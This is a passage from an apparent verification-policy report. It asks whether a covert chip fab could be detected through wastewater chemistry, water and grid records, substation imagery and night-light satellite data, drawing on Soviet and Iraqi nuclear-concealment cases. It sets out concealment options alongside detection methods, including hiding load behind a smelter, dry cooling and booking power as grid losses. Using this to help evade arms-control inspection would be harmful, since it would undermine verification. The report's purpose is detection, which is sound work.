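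In a very small fab, water use, like power use, probably doesn't fall in proportion to output. At 10,000 to 24,000 litres per wafer, a line that starts 100 wafers a month would need only 30 to 80 m³ a day. It would probably use more than that, because cleaning tools trickle water while idle and the scrubbers run even when there are no wafers in the plant.

### What is in the wastewater

The treatment systems that NIST lists at Phoenix are a fair guide to what is in the wastewater. They include acid neutralisation, separate systems for fluoride, ammonia and TMAH, and a unit that recovers sulphuric acid. Later stages soften the water, treat it with bacteria and concentrate the brine.

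Fluoride comes mainly from hydrofluoric acid, which etches silicon dioxide. Operators add calcium, which reacts with the fluoride to form calcium fluoride, a solid that settles out as sludge. A little fluoride always stays dissolved. Pure water saturated with calcium fluoride contains about 8 mg of fluoride per litre, and treatment plants often get no lower than 10 to 20 mg per litre without a further polishing step.

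Ammonia in fab wastewater comes from cleaning baths. Operators can strip it out with air or let bacteria turn it into nitrogen gas. Even if they don't remove it, it is a poor clue because ordinary sewage also contains a lot of it.

TMAH (tetramethylammonium hydroxide) develops the light-sensitive resist after exposure. It is toxic, and few industries outside chips and displays use it in quantity. Bacteria can break it down into ammonia and carbon dioxide, and also methane if there is no oxygen. A good treatment plant therefore removes the chemical in the wastewater that most strongly suggests a chip factory and leaves common ones behind.

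Copper enters the water when machines plate the chip's wiring and polish it flat. Precipitation or ion exchange removes most of it. Micron plans to send its copper sulphate waste to a contractor in Ohio for recovery. The copper that escapes is hard to distinguish from the copper that pipes and vehicle brakes shed in any city.

PFAS are a large family of fluorine-based compounds, sometimes called "forever chemicals" because they hardly degrade. Tom's Hardware's *New Micron lawsuit reignites fight over New York fab* reports that they occur in nearly all of chipmaking. Bacteria barely break them down, so an operator has to filter them out or keep them out of the drain. TSMC intends to collect its PFAS-bearing chemicals in closed tanks and send them off site. Onondaga County (2025) plans to set PFAS limits in Micron's permit at Clay and to require regular monitoring of 40 compounds.

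According to TechSpot, two campaign groups sued in July 2026 to annul the permits for the site and for the county plant that will treat its wastewater. They argue that PFAS could reach the Oneida River without enforceable limits. If the limits and monitoring at one of the most closely watched fab projects in the United States can be disputed in court, an arms-control agreement should not count on routine discharge data to reveal a secret fab.

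### What a water sample could show

Dilution can hide a fab's discharge from someone sampling a river. If the small fab discharges 600 m³ a day containing 10 mg of fluoride per litre, it releases 6 kg of fluoride a day. In a modest river flowing at 10 m³ a second, this adds 0.007 mg per litre, which nobody would notice because rivers commonly carry 0.1 to 0.3 mg per litre naturally. The large fab, discharging 24,000 m³ a day at the same strength, would add 0.28 mg per litre and roughly double the natural level. Patient sampling above and below the outfall would detect that increase.

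Sewers are a better place to look. If the small fab's 6 kg of fluoride a day reached a municipal plant that treats 40,000 m³ a day, it would add 0.15 mg per litre, which is noticeable unless the local utility already adds fluoride to tap water, typically 0.7 mg per litre. TMAH has a much lower background concentration. If the fab's wastewater still contained 1 mg of TMAH per litre after treatment, it would add about 15 micrograms per litre to the municipal sewage, which a good laboratory can measure. With thorough biological treatment, the increase might be a hundred times smaller.

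A positive TMAH result would suggest some kind of electronics manufacturing, but not necessarily chipmaking, since display factories use the same developer. It also wouldn't show which chips a plant makes or how many. A clean sample would be weak evidence against a fab, because the operator may have treated the water well or trucked the waste away.

Removing chemicals from the water creates waste that has to be trucked away. According to the Commerce Department's draft, each Clay fab would produce about 6,900 gallons (26 m³) of acid and solvent waste a day, roughly one tanker load. Treatment also produces sludge. Those fabs are very large, however. If waste scales with power use, a 5 MW plant would produce less than two drums of acid and solvent waste a day.

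### Who could notice

In an open country, a large fab generates many public records about its water use before it makes anything. The county water authority that would supply Micron's site in Clay, New York, has a capacity of 77 MGD and delivers 36 MGD on average. It would need upgraded pumps and treatment works, new transmission mains and, beyond the second fab, a new permit to take more water from Lake Ontario. According to the *State Environmental Quality Review (SEQR) Findings Statement* (2026) from NYSDEC, the state's environmental regulator, the county will build a new industrial wastewater plant and pipelines to carry Micron's wastewater out and bring reclaimed water back. The permitted discharge to the Oneida River rises from 10 MGD to 30.8 MGD for the first two fabs alone.

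Most of this is public. The county has posted the conceptual design report for the wastewater plant, and the discharge permit runs from May 2026 to April 2031. WRVO (2025) reports that the construction timetable has slipped by at least two years, so the documents will precede the first wafer by years. The Commerce Department expects the site to discharge 1 to 3.7 MGD of wastewater during startup, so a searcher with access to sewer records might detect a large fab before it produces chips in volume.

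TSMC's Phoenix site leaves similar evidence. The company needs over 600 permits, and its agreement with the city guarantees up to 11.4 million gallons of water per day for the first two fabs. The site's water reclamation plant covers 15 acres.

A state that builds an undeclared fab controls most of the permits and water bills that could reveal it. It can exempt the site from discharge permits, bill the water to another business such as a brewery, or keep no records of the plant. An agreement could oblige states to hand over records of large water users, but inspectors would then be relying on data from the state they suspect. The records would help most where the utility is private, or where a company is hiding the fab from its own government. Even a government would find it hard to keep every pipe-layer and clerk quiet, though their reports would be human intelligence rather than evidence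 from the water itself.

The physical works are harder to falsify. The large fab's water main must be about half a metre wide to carry 24,000 m³ a day, and its trench may be visible from the air for months. Treatment basins and clarifiers are also easy to see, unless the operator roofs them over. A 150 mm pipe, the kind that runs under many residential streets, could carry twice the small fab's daily intake. A violator who took over an old textile mill or dairy would already have a water supply and a drain.

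Wells avoid the public supply entirely. They lower the water table around them, and the standard formula for steady flow to a well gives the size of the effect:

drawdown at distance r = Q ÷ (2πT) × ln(R ÷ r)

Q is the pumping rate, T measures how easily water moves through the aquifer, and R is the distance at which the effect fades out. In a good aquifer, with T at 500 m² a day and R at 5 km, the large fab pumping 24,000 m³ a day would lower the water level 1 km away by about 12 m. Neighbouring farmers would complain as their wells ran dry. The small fab, pumping 600 m³ a day, would lower it by 0.3 m, which is less than the seasonal change in many aquifers.

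Satellites cannot show how much water a single plant uses. The GRACE missions, which infer changes in groundwater from small changes in gravity, can detect a change of about 1.5 km³, equivalent to a centimetre of water over some 150,000 km². The large fab evaporates 0.0026 km³ a year, several hundred times less. Radar satellites can measure the ground sinking over a heavily pumped aquifer, but pumping for irrigation causes the same sinking.

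### Recycling, dry cooling and their price in electricity

TSMC aims for "near zero liquid discharge" in Phoenix. NIST describes a water recycling plant there that would recycle at least 95% of the water by 2028, while TSMC told Axios to expect 85% at first and 90% or more later. Micron aims for up to 75% at Clay, counting reuse both on and off the site. These are plans, but the Phoenix recycling plant copies one already operating at TSMC's fab in Taiwan, so high rates are almost certainly possible.

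Recycling wastewater uses little electricity. Biological treatment and membranes together take perhaps 3 kWh per cubic metre. The last and saltiest tenth of the water goes to brine concentrators, which boil it off and condense it again. Boiling a cubic metre with no heat recovery would take about 680 kWh, but the concentrators compress the vapour and reuse its heat, so they need roughly 20 kWh. On those assumptions, treating all 13.83 MGD of the Phoenix wastewater would take about 11 MW, or 3% of the three fabs' load, which a violator would hardly notice. The leftover salt and sludge leave by truck.

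Eliminating the evaporation requires a different way of cooling, such as air-cooled chillers. These need more electricity because they have to release heat at a higher temperature. In the 50 MW example, they might move three units of heat per unit of electricity instead of five, which would take 11.7 MW instead of 7 MW. The extra 4.7 MW adds 9% to the plant's load, minus the electricity no longer needed for tower fans and pumps. The increase would be close to zero in a cold winter, when outside air can do much of the cooling directly, and much larger on a summer afternoon in Phoenix.

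Dry cooling uses about 75 kWh for each cubic metre of water it saves, some twenty times the energy needed to get the same amount by desalinating seawater. A commercial operator would therefore choose it only where water is extremely scarce or the plant is small, but someone hiding a fab might well use it anyway.

A fab beside a river or the sea can instead pump water through once and return it slightly warmer, with almost no evaporation on site. But carrying away 50 MW with a rise of 8 °C takes about 130,000 m³ of water a day, so the intake and outfall would be large and the discharge would create a warm plume. The method suits a coastal chemical complex that already has a large intake and outfall.

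If the medium fab combined dry cooling with 95% recycling, its intake would fall from 8,000 m³ a day to about 280 m³, mostly to replace water lost in the scrubbers and in the leftover brine. Its electricity use would rise by about 11%. In proportion, the small fab would need 28 m³ a day, or one road tanker, and an extra half a megawatt. It may actually need three or four tankers a day, because small treatment systems are less efficient and idle flows would make up a larger share of its intake. Even so, the plant could do without a water connection.

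## Can electricity records and new grid connections expose a fab?

A fab that buys its power leaves evidence in the utility's meter records and in the lines and transformers built to supply it. Outsiders can read the meter records only if the holder shares them, and in a state that is cheating, the holder may be helping to hide the fab. Lines and substations are mostly outdoors, where satellites can photograph them without anyone's permission.

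### What the meter records

The meter at a large factory typically stores the average power for every 15 or 30 minutes of the year. For the medium reference fab, those readings would be nearly constant, because little of its load depends on the weather. They might range from 47 MW on a winter night to 53 MW on a summer afternoon, a load factor of 94%. The load of a town with the same 50 MW average might fall to 30 MW before dawn and reach 90 MW on its busiest evening, a load factor of 56%.

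If a small fab shares a substation with a town, its load shows most clearly in the lowest reading of the night. Suppose the town averages 10 MW, with a low of 6 MW and a peak of 18 MW. A 5 MW fab raises the low to 11 MW, an increase of more than 80%, but raises the peak by only 28%. An analyst with night readings from before and after the fab started up would almost certainly notice the increase. Monthly totals would also rise by half, but an analyst with only those totals could not tell a fab from a new shopping centre.

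Utilities also measure reactive power, but it is a poor clue to what a plant makes. Motors and transformers draw extra current to build up their magnetic fields, then return the energy a moment later. This current does no useful work but takes up capacity in the lines, so utilities charge large customers who draw too much of it. The medium fab would need about 16 megavars, the unit of reactive power, if 95% of its apparent power did useful work, and about 7 if 99% did. Engineers can choose almost any value in this range by installing capacitors or electronic motor drives.

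A fab's slow recovery from a voltage dip can help expose it. When lightning strikes a transmission line, the voltage sags over a wide area for about a tenth of a second, until breakers cut off the fault. A town's load recovers within minutes, but in a fab, relays may drop out and pumps and tools may shut themselves down. An industry standard, SEMI F47, requires tools to keep running through a drop to half the normal voltage for a fifth of a second, so a fab gets through many dips unharmed. After a worse dip, its load falls at once and climbs back over hours or days. A fast recorder on the right line would catch that slow return, though other continuous plants also restart slowly, and batteries on the sensitive tools would hide part of it.

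A commercial fab that suffers voltage dips complains to its utility, asks for the fault records and pays for a second line, so the utility's staff usually know which customer is the chipmaker. A covert fab would have to put up with the dips or give the utility's engineers another explanation for needing such steady power.

### What share of demand stands out

A new load that is easy to find in the readings of one line is hard to find in a province's total, because regional demand also changes with the weather, economic growth and every other factory that opens. If correcting for temperature and holidays leaves an error of about 1% in a month's total, a lasting rise of 2% would be worth asking about. The table applies this 2% threshold and assumes 0.8 kW per person, roughly China's average with industry included.

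| Reference fab | Addition to demand in a city of 500,000 (400 MW) | In a province of 10 million (8 GW) | In a country of 100 million (80 GW) | Largest area where it adds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 5 MW | 1.3% | 0.06% | 0.006% | 250 MW, about 310,000 people |
| Medium, 50 MW | 13% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 2.5 GW, about 3 million people |
| Large, 200 MW | 50% | 2.5% | 0.25% | 10 GW, about 12 million people |

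The 2% threshold makes the search look easier than it would be. If a country publishes figures for 300 areas, about seven will exceed the threshold in any month by chance, and others will exceed it because an ordinary factory has opened.

A government could also record the fab's electricity as grid losses. Grids lose some power as heat in the wires and some to theft. If the province in the table reports losses of 6%, the medium fab would raise them to 6.6%, which no one would question. The large fab would raise them to 8.5%, and an attentive regulator would ask why.

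The largest fabs use so much electricity that no statistical analysis is needed to detect them. WSYR's *National Grid Seeks Public Input on Underground Power Lines* (2025) compares the expected electricity use of Micron's four fabs at Clay to that of New Hampshire and Vermont combined. According to James (2026), in *South Korea's $880 billion chip and AI plan*, the planned chip cluster at Yongin needs roughly a quarter as much electricity as Seoul, nearly all of it delivered by the grid from elsewhere.

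### Who holds the figures

The local utility has each customer's electricity meter readings and bills. The transmission operator records the flow through every large substation, usually every few seconds. Regulators and statistical offices collect annual totals, which can't be used to identify a single plant.

In the United States, the Energy Information Administration publishes hourly demand for each grid area and yearly sales for each utility, split into residential, commercial and industrial customers. Grid operators in Europe publish hourly demand for countries or market zones. Utilities normally keep each customer's use confidential. Planning documents can be more informative than consumption data, because engineers must forecast a big load before they can serve it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's draft for Clay, for example, includes the grid operator's large-load projection for 2030,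 which covers Micron's first two fabs.

A new grid connection can be public even when the terms of a power contract are not. In an open docket before the Kentucky Public Service Commission, the utility Big Rivers applied to build a 3.8-mile, 161 kV line to a new substation in McCracken County, so the line's route was public. Big Rivers and the local distribution company had also asked the commission to approve a special power contract and keep it confidential, and its terms were not disclosed.

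An agreement would have to give inspectors much more than this. They would want a list of every customer above some size, perhaps 2 MW, with each customer's coordinates and stated purpose. They would also need wiring diagrams of the substations, readings at intervals of an hour or less, and the right to visit any customer on the list. Because the host state could falsify its readings, inspectors would need to install their own sealed meters in at least a sample of substations.

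Well-placed meters could reveal a fab that is missing from the electricity records. If a substation sends 100 MW into the surrounding district, good meters can measure that flow to within about 0.5%, or 0.5 MW. If engineers know the losses in the local wires to within one percentage point, that adds another 1 MW of uncertainty. An unrecorded 5 MW fab would draw at least three times the combined error. The state could record the load under a false name, such as a textile mill, but inspectors could then visit the mill.

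Outsiders without such rights have little data. Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest that a state might measure grid activity with its own devices, and a recorder plugged into an ordinary socket can log a grid's frequency. But in a grid as large as continental Europe's, losing 1,000 MW moves the frequency by about 0.05 Hz, so the sudden stop of a 200 MW fab would move it by about 0.01 Hz, which is less than it normally varies throughout the day.

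### Checking one official figure against another

Outsiders have long used governments' published electricity figures to test claims about other things. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then the Communist Party's leader in Liaoning province, told the American ambassador that he judged the local economy by its electricity use, rail freight and bank lending, because he thought the output figures were man-made. The remark became famous after diplomatic cables were leaked.

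Checks of official figures against energy records have had mixed results. The economist Thomas Rawski pointed out in 2001 that China's official output had grown by nearly 25% between 1997 and 2000 while its official energy use had fallen by almost 13%. He concluded that the government was overstating growth. But electricity use had risen by about a fifth over those years, and Chinese statisticians later raised their coal figures enough to eliminate the fall in energy use. Many small coal mines that officials had counted as closed had stayed open. Rawski was right that the output and energy figures were inconsistent, but much of the error was in the energy figures.

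Similar doubts arose in 2015, when China reported economic growth of 6.9% but electricity use rose by only 0.5%. A slump in steel and cement, which use a lot of electricity for each yuan they earn, explains much of the gap, though some economists took it as evidence that the growth was invented.

In these disputes, economists could not agree on what caused discrepancies of six percentage points or more across a whole economy. A large fab adds 2.5% to the electricity demand of a province of ten million people, and a medium one adds 0.6%. Published totals are therefore far too coarse to reveal a fab, but they can show that a government's figures are inconsistent, which might support a request for better data.

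### What the builders leave at Clay

Micron's connection in New York is unusually well documented. National Grid, the local utility, plans eight underground 345 kV circuits from its existing Clay Substation to the four fab areas, two for each fab. At 1,000 amperes, one 345 kV circuit carries about 600 megavolt-amperes (MVA), or roughly 600 MW for a plant with a good power factor. Micron's worst-case load was about 460 MW per fab, so either circuit in a pair could probably supply a fab alone while engineers repaired the other.

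Paperwork for the power line to Micron's New York fab began long before the digging. National Grid had applied for a state certificate by February 2024, according to its *Micron Electric Service Article VII Fact Sheet* (2024). The process includes public hearings, a commission order and a separate plan for how to build the line. ENR's *New York Greenlights Power Link for Micron's $100B Megafab* reports that the state's Public Service Commission approved the route and the first phase of the substation's expansion on 16 October 2025, and that the commission's chair said no party had opposed the application.

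The schedule still slipped. National Grid's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the start of work in late 2025 and the first power in spring 2027. Its *Construction Commencement Notice* (2026) moves the start to March 2026, completion to early autumn 2028 and the first power to winter 2029. Electricity would then arrive about five years after the application.

The whole electrical project covers 39 acres (16 hectares), according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, including the enlarged substation, the lines and the underground ducts. The substation's extension takes up about ten of those acres, equal to a square 200 m on a side. In free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which have 10 m pixels, the extension would fill about 400 pixels and appear as a pale patch of gravel where there had been trees or grass. Commercial images with pixels of half a metre or less would show the transformers,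 steel frames and individual switches.

Satellite images would also show the cable work while it was under way. The eight circuits run under and beside Caughdenoy Road, each 0.95 to 2.07 miles long, for a total of 8 to 16 miles. Crews will dig trenches, lay concrete-encased ducts and backfill with material that carries heat away from the cables. Open ground, spoil heaps and jointing pits will be visible for about two years, but almost nothing will show after crews repave the road.

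An analyst who first looked at Clay in 2030 could still learn something from the substation. Where a circuit goes underground, the overhead conductors usually end at tall insulators, and a cable runs from there into the ground. Eight such endings with no towers leading away would mean eight buried circuits, and the size of the endings would suggest how much power the circuits can carry. The image would not show where the circuits go. Buried alternating-current cables at this voltage rarely run more than a few tens of kilometres without extra equipment, but even a circle with a radius of 2.07 miles covers 35 km². Some utilities put the switchgear inside a building, in sealed metal tubes full of insulating gas, and then the cable endings are hidden too.

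At Clay, an analyst doesn't need this evidence, because the fabs are much easier to see than their power supply. Each will cover 27.5 acres, according to ConstructConnect, nearly three times the area of the substation's extension, on a campus of 1,377 acres. A substation is more useful evidence at a site where the building looks ordinary, because a plain warehouse would not normally need two 345 kV circuits.

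### When a state buries the line on purpose

Iraq supplied a secret plant of about this size by buried cable in the late 1980s. The plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, was meant to enrich uranium with large electromagnets. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis and Kay, describes what they and other United Nations inspectors found there in 1991. A 30 kV underground line ran to the site from a major substation several kilometres away. Underground lines also ran from a 175 MW substation on the site to two buildings beside the main hall, which together contained about 130 transformers of 1 MW each. The Federation of American Scientists gives 150 MW for the distant substation and notes that the site had "no visible electrical capacity". Both 150 MW and 175 MW are close to the load of the large reference fab.

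Carrying 150 MW at 30 kV takes nearly 2,900 amperes, so the line must have been a bundle of several cables. A commercial builder would have used a higher-voltage overhead line, which is better engineering, but the concealment worked. During the 1991 Gulf War, analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or missile factory. They realised its importance only after an American pilot, diverted from another mission, hit the largest building with a few rockets and hundreds of people rushed to remove equipment. A defector who said he had worked on the project as an electrical engineer then made it much easier to work out the site's purpose.

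The electrical evidence was good enough to identify the plant once inspectors were on the ground, but it was useless from above. Iraq had told the first team that the site made transformers, but the amount of power, the layout of the main building and the supporting utilities suggested electromagnetic separation.

The Iraqi plant is limited evidence for two reasons. Only eight of the seventy separators planned for its main building were running when the war began, so it was drawing far less power than its connection allowed, and grid analysts had no large load to find. Iraq also had plenty of hydroelectric capacity that was often idle, so the plant would not have forced it to build new power stations.

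Other states have buried facilities but left their electrical equipment exposed. Iran put the enrichment halls at Natanz underground but left the main transformer substation outdoors. Israel attacked the substation and cut the site off from the local grid, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran Prioritizes Removal and Dispersal of Industrial Chillers at Natanz*.

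### Connections for each size of fab

Utilities supply larger loads at higher voltages, because the same power at a higher voltage needs less current and thinner wire. The table gives rules of thumb from ordinary practice, with currents calculated at a power factor of 0.95.

| Reference fab | Usual voltage | Current | What the builders add | Time from request to power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 5 MW | 10 to 35 kV | 240 A at 12.47 kV | A few transformers in a yard or a room, under 0.1 hectare | 6 to 18 months |
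| Medium, 50 MW | 66 to 138 kV | 220 A at 138 kV | Its own substation with two transformers, 0.5 to 1.5 hectares | 2 to 4 years |
| Large, 200 MW | 138 to 400 kV | 350 A at 345 kV | Its own substation and at least two lines, 2 to 5 hectares | 3 to 6 years |

Large fabs normally have a substation on site. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment Micron Boise* lists one among the supporting buildings at Micron's Idaho fab, along with a central utility plant and water treatment works.

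Much of the lead time is spent on paperwork that a government can waive. Even where the law requires review, a slightly shorter line may be exempt. According to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves two new transmission lines* (2025), the commission rules on the siting of lines that run at 345 kV or more and are over five miles long, and it must decide within a year of the application. One of the two lines it approved in July 2025 had already been in the regional operator's plan for three years. A connection like Clay's, with no circuit longer than 2.07 miles, would fall outside that law. A violator who builds close to an existing high-voltage substation therefore avoids both long rows of towers and the records that go with them.

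The other delay is in getting equipment, since buyers without spares currently wait two years or more for large power transformers. A state with a strategic reserve of transformers could shorten this wait considerably and would leave no export record.

New substations are also common, with hundreds built around the world every year for ordinary reasons. For example, National Grid's upgrade of the wider New York network includes building new substations and rearranging old ones to improve reliability, according to its *Project Information and FAQs*. An analyst would look for a substation with large incoming lines, few or no lines going out to homes, and no obvious customer nearby.

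### A photograph of a control room

CIA analysts used almost exactly this test in 1958. Henry Lowenhaupt, an officer in the agency's Nuclear Energy Division, described the work in *The Decryption of a Picture*, published in the summer 1967 issue of the agency's classified journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. He wrote that his colleague Charles Reeves showed him a picture from the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok* of the room in Sverdlovsk where dispatchers controlled the Urals electricity system. A diagram of the network hung on the wall behind them. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges.

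Reeves had once run a similar control room for the Boston Edison Company. At the CIA he had to work out how much power reached three atomic sites: the plutonium complex at Kyshtym, a uranium enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, and an unidentified complex in a closed area near Nizhnyaya Tura. The enrichment plant worked by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and takes enormous amounts of electricity, so an analyst who knew how much power the plant received could estimate its output. Another CIA branch was using official totals to answer the same question, subtracting ordinary consumption from regional generation. Managers doubted that either method would give a reliable answer.

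Reeves first identified the Kama hydroelectric station, which had 24 small generators. Its panel was far longer than the others on the board, and he recognised the pattern of its connections from a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. Soviet publications had also described the 220 kV lines from Kama to Sverdlovsk and on towards Chelyabinsk, so he could follow them across the board and name the stations they met. Dots on two of the panels matched the five and eight generators that a British delegation had counted at two power stations in 1957. From this he knew what the symbols meant and that south was on the right.

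The three atomic sites were then easy to guess, because the diagram showed large substations in places where no city needed them. They were harder to prove, because the crucial lines lay beyond the cropped edge of the picture and Soviet publications gave a false destination, Sverdlovsk, for the new 220 kV line from Nizhnyaya Tura. But a Soviet book celebrating forty years of electric power in the Urals gave the line's true length, 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk.

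Photographs from camera balloons that the United States had sent across the Soviet Union filled other gaps. Some showed the strips that builders had cleared through the forest for power lines, and Reeves judged from the width of one strip that it carried two 110 kV lines. A balloon found late in the water off Iceland had photographed the route past the city of Nizhniy Tagil. The lines did not stop at the city, so the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed only to serve the atomic sites.

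The work took about five months and drew on at least 103 Soviet publications, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, 4 from visiting delegations and about 25 local photographs. In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the enrichment plant was receiving 1,000 MW, give or take 15%, over ten lines. He put the Kyshtym reactor at 150 MW, give or take 30%, and the unidentified complex at up to 100 MW.

Lowenhaupt had wanted aerial photographs since the 1940s, expecting them to show a plant's electricity and cooling-water use. In *Mission to Birch Woods* he recalls persuading the Air Force to propose a flight over the Urals, but the Secretary of State refused in December 1949. A U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk in July 1959, and the analysts concluded that Reeves's figure was about 10% too high. The substations at Nizhnyaya Tura were arranged as Reeves had deduced, and the complex there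 turned out to make and store nuclear weapons.

The Nizhnyaya Tura site is a better parallel for a hidden fab than the enrichment plant, though the estimate for the plant is better known. The site drew no more than 100 MW and its purpose was unknown, but it seemed significant because no city needed its power supply. Reeves had help that someone searching for fabs might lack, since the CIA already knew that the area was closed and suspected atomic work there. His margin of error at the enrichment plant was 150 MW either way, enough to hide three medium fabs.

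The Soviet government tried hard to hide its nuclear sites. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes ten closed cities that appeared on no map. In 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the project's science director, urged moving the plutonium plant to a lakeside so that no steam would rise from cooling towers, but the power lines still had to cross the forest. Bukharin reports that by 1965 American analysts had reasonably accurate figures for the power entering the diffusion plants, based on satellite pictures and analysis of the grid. But they had only a vague idea of how much enriched uranium came out, because they didn't know how efficiently the plants used the power. A fab's load would leave its output similarly uncertain, since the same 5 MW can support a hundred wafers a month or fifteen hundred.

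### Borrowing another factory's connection

A small fab may not need its own grid connection, and it could be hard to detect inside a larger site, as the centrifuges at the Verkh Neyvinsk enrichment plant were. Soviet engineers began running a pilot centrifuge plant there in 1957, a year before the picture appeared in *Ogonyok*. Centrifuges enrich uranium with a small fraction of the electricity that diffusion needs. Bukharin writes that a full industrial plant was working at the site by 1964. That year, American intelligence judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the diffusion complex was so large. Analysts had measured the site's power to within about 10% but missed the centrifuges. The small reference fab would draw one thirtieth as much power as Reeves's error margin.

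How easily electricity records expose a fab hidden at another industrial site depends on how much power the site already uses. A 5 MW fab would double the load of a 5 MW textile mill, and anyone with the bills would notice. It would add 10% at a 50 MW paper mill, about as much as a new production line, and just over 1% at an aluminium smelter drawing 400 MW.

Inspectors could check whether a factory is hiding a fab by comparing its electricity use with its output. Smelters need about 14 MWh for each tonne of aluminium, so a 400 MW smelter makes roughly 250,000 tonnes a year. Electricity use per tonne varies by about 7% either way between efficient and inefficient smelters. That variation would hide a 5 MW fab, but a 50 MW fab would make the smelter appear to use 12% too much electricity. To hide a 200 MW fab, the smelter would have to report 50% more metal than it made. The test works only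 if the production figures are honest or an inspector can count the smelting pots.

Some factories would be poor places to hide a fab's electricity use. Steelworks with electric arc furnaces make the voltage flicker all day, which a fab's tools would not tolerate without expensive correction. A factory that works one shift uses little electricity at night, so a fab behind its meter would show up in the night readings. Violators would do better with a chemical works or paper mill that runs continuously, or with a closed mill that still pays for its old supply. Analysts could notice that a closed mill still draws power though it no longer ships goods.

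The public grid can also have spare capacity. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Final Decision* on a new substation for the city of Plymouth describes two transformers rated at up to 25 MVA each and space for four 12.47 kV circuits, of which the utility planned to use two. One of the unused circuits could supply a small fab. The substation would look the same from above, and the only new construction would be an ordinary distribution line. The load would still appear in the utility's records, under whatever name the customer gave.

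Hiding a medium fab's electricity use behind an existing factory's is much harder. Few factories have 50 MW to spare, and most of those are smelters, steelworks, refineries and large chemical plants. A country has a few dozen to a few hundred of these sites, all of them known, and inspectors could visit every one in a year or two. A 200 MW fab could take over a smelter's power supply, but the owner would have to shut down the smelter, leaving its potrooms cold.

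A 5 MW fab inside a large plant that runs continuously would not change the utility's monthly accounts or the look of the substation enough for anyone to act on. But it would need its own transformers, with five or six megavolt-amperes of capacity, and heavy cables leading to a building the declared process doesn't need. Inspectors with the site's wiring diagram and permission to walk along the cables could probably find it in a day.

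## Can night-time light images show a fab?

Meter readings and wiring diagrams belong to the utility and the host state, but anyone can download satellite images of a country's lights at night. These images record only the visible and near-infrared light that reaches the satellite, although people often read them as maps of electricity use. Lamps under a roof, vacuum pumps and chillers add nothing to the images.

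### What the satellites record

The main public instrument for night-time light images is the Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS), which flies on three American weather satellites that cross each place at about 1:30 a.m. local time. Its channel for faint light, the Day/Night Band, covers wavelengths from 0.5 to 0.9 µm in pixels 742 m wide (Cao and Bai, 2014, *Quantitative Analysis of VIIRS DNB Nightlight Point Source for Light Power Estimation*). Each pixel covers 55 hectares, enough for a whole fab and several of its neighbours.

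The band measures radiance, the brightness of a patch of ground from above, in nanowatts per square centimetre per steradian (nW for short). Open sea on a dark night measures about 0.2 nW, while the brightest pixels in Geneva ranged from 190 to 505 nW on five nights in 2014. Engineers specified a minimum of 3 nW, but the band's noise floor turned out to be about 0.05 nW. Cao and Bai found a 34 m crab-fishing boat in the Bering Sea and estimated the power of its lamps at 3.6 kW.

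Moonlight, haze and cloud limit the use of the raw data. NASA's Black Marble products correct for them and give daily, monthly and yearly values on a grid of 15 arc-seconds, about 460 m at the equator. *Black Marble User Guide (Collection 2.0)* (Wang, Román and colleagues, 2024) describes a field test of the daily product on dark farmland in Puerto Rico. A team shone 16 W of light onto a reflective target of 30 m², and the product registered 0.43 nW above the background. In tests over 30 regions worldwide, NASA put the smallest detectable radiance at 0.1 to 0.7 nW. The detection limit of the uncorrected data was several times worse on moonlit nights, particularly over deserts.

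SDGSAT-1, a Chinese satellite launched in November 2021, takes finer images of night lights, with 10 m pixels in black and white and 40 m pixels in colour, according to EUSPA, the European Union's space programme agency. About 5,500 of the 10 m pixels fit inside one VIIRS pixel, so an analyst could make out a car park, a gate and the road between them. DarkerSky4CE's *Light Pollution* lists an 11-day revisit cycle and says users must submit a proposal to get the data. The Chinese Academy of Sciences runs the satellite, so inspectors could hardly rely on it if China were the suspect. Some commercial satellites photograph lights in pixels of about a metre, but only over the small areas a customer orders.

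### Why the link with electricity breaks down

Economists and geographers have good reasons to use night lights as a stand-in for electricity statistics. Shi, Yu and colleagues tested the method on China's economic output and electricity use at several geographic scales in *Evaluating the ability of NPP-VIIRS nighttime light data*. Other researchers compared monthly electricity use in 14 provinces of southern China with VIIRS's monthly images. They removed pixels dimmer than 0.3 nW and fitted a curve for each month. On average, light accounted for 89% of the variation in electricity use (R² = 0.89), but the estimates were still off by 16%. *Exploring the Relation between NPP-VIIRS Nighttime Lights and Carbon Footprint, Population Growth* (2023) cites this work and attempts the same for the United Arab Emirates.

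For a search, the 16% error matters more than the R² of 0.89. In a province that draws 8 GW, a 16% error is 1.3 GW, more than six large reference fabs draw. The high R² is also largely due to differences in population. A province with more people has more street lamps, homes and factories, so light and electricity use rise together even if the factories give off no light.

The fit between light and power use depends on the mix of users, which changes from place to place. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of electric power consumption using nighttime light remote sensing data*, sorted 263 Chinese cities into types before estimating their power use, because a single formula for all of them gave larger errors. Chen, Cai and colleagues, in *A novel classification regression method for gridded electric power consumption estimation*, point out that the relation between light and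 power varies between prefectures, the level of government below a province, and that researchers tend to overlook this.

Switching to a different type of lamp also disturbs the relation. About a third of the power a white LED radiates is blue light outside the VIIRS band, while nearly all the light from an old sodium lamp falls inside it. A city that replaces its sodium lamps with LEDs can therefore look dimmer in the images even if its streets look as bright as before.

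These errors partly cancel across a province, where thousands of homes and shops offset one odd factory. At a single site nothing offsets them.

### A 50 MW fab and a warehouse

Suppose the medium reference fab occupies 20 hectares, of which 8 are roads, car parks and service yards. LED lighting for such areas uses about 0.4 W per square metre, so the outdoor lamps would draw about 32 kW, or 0.06% of the fab's 50 MW.

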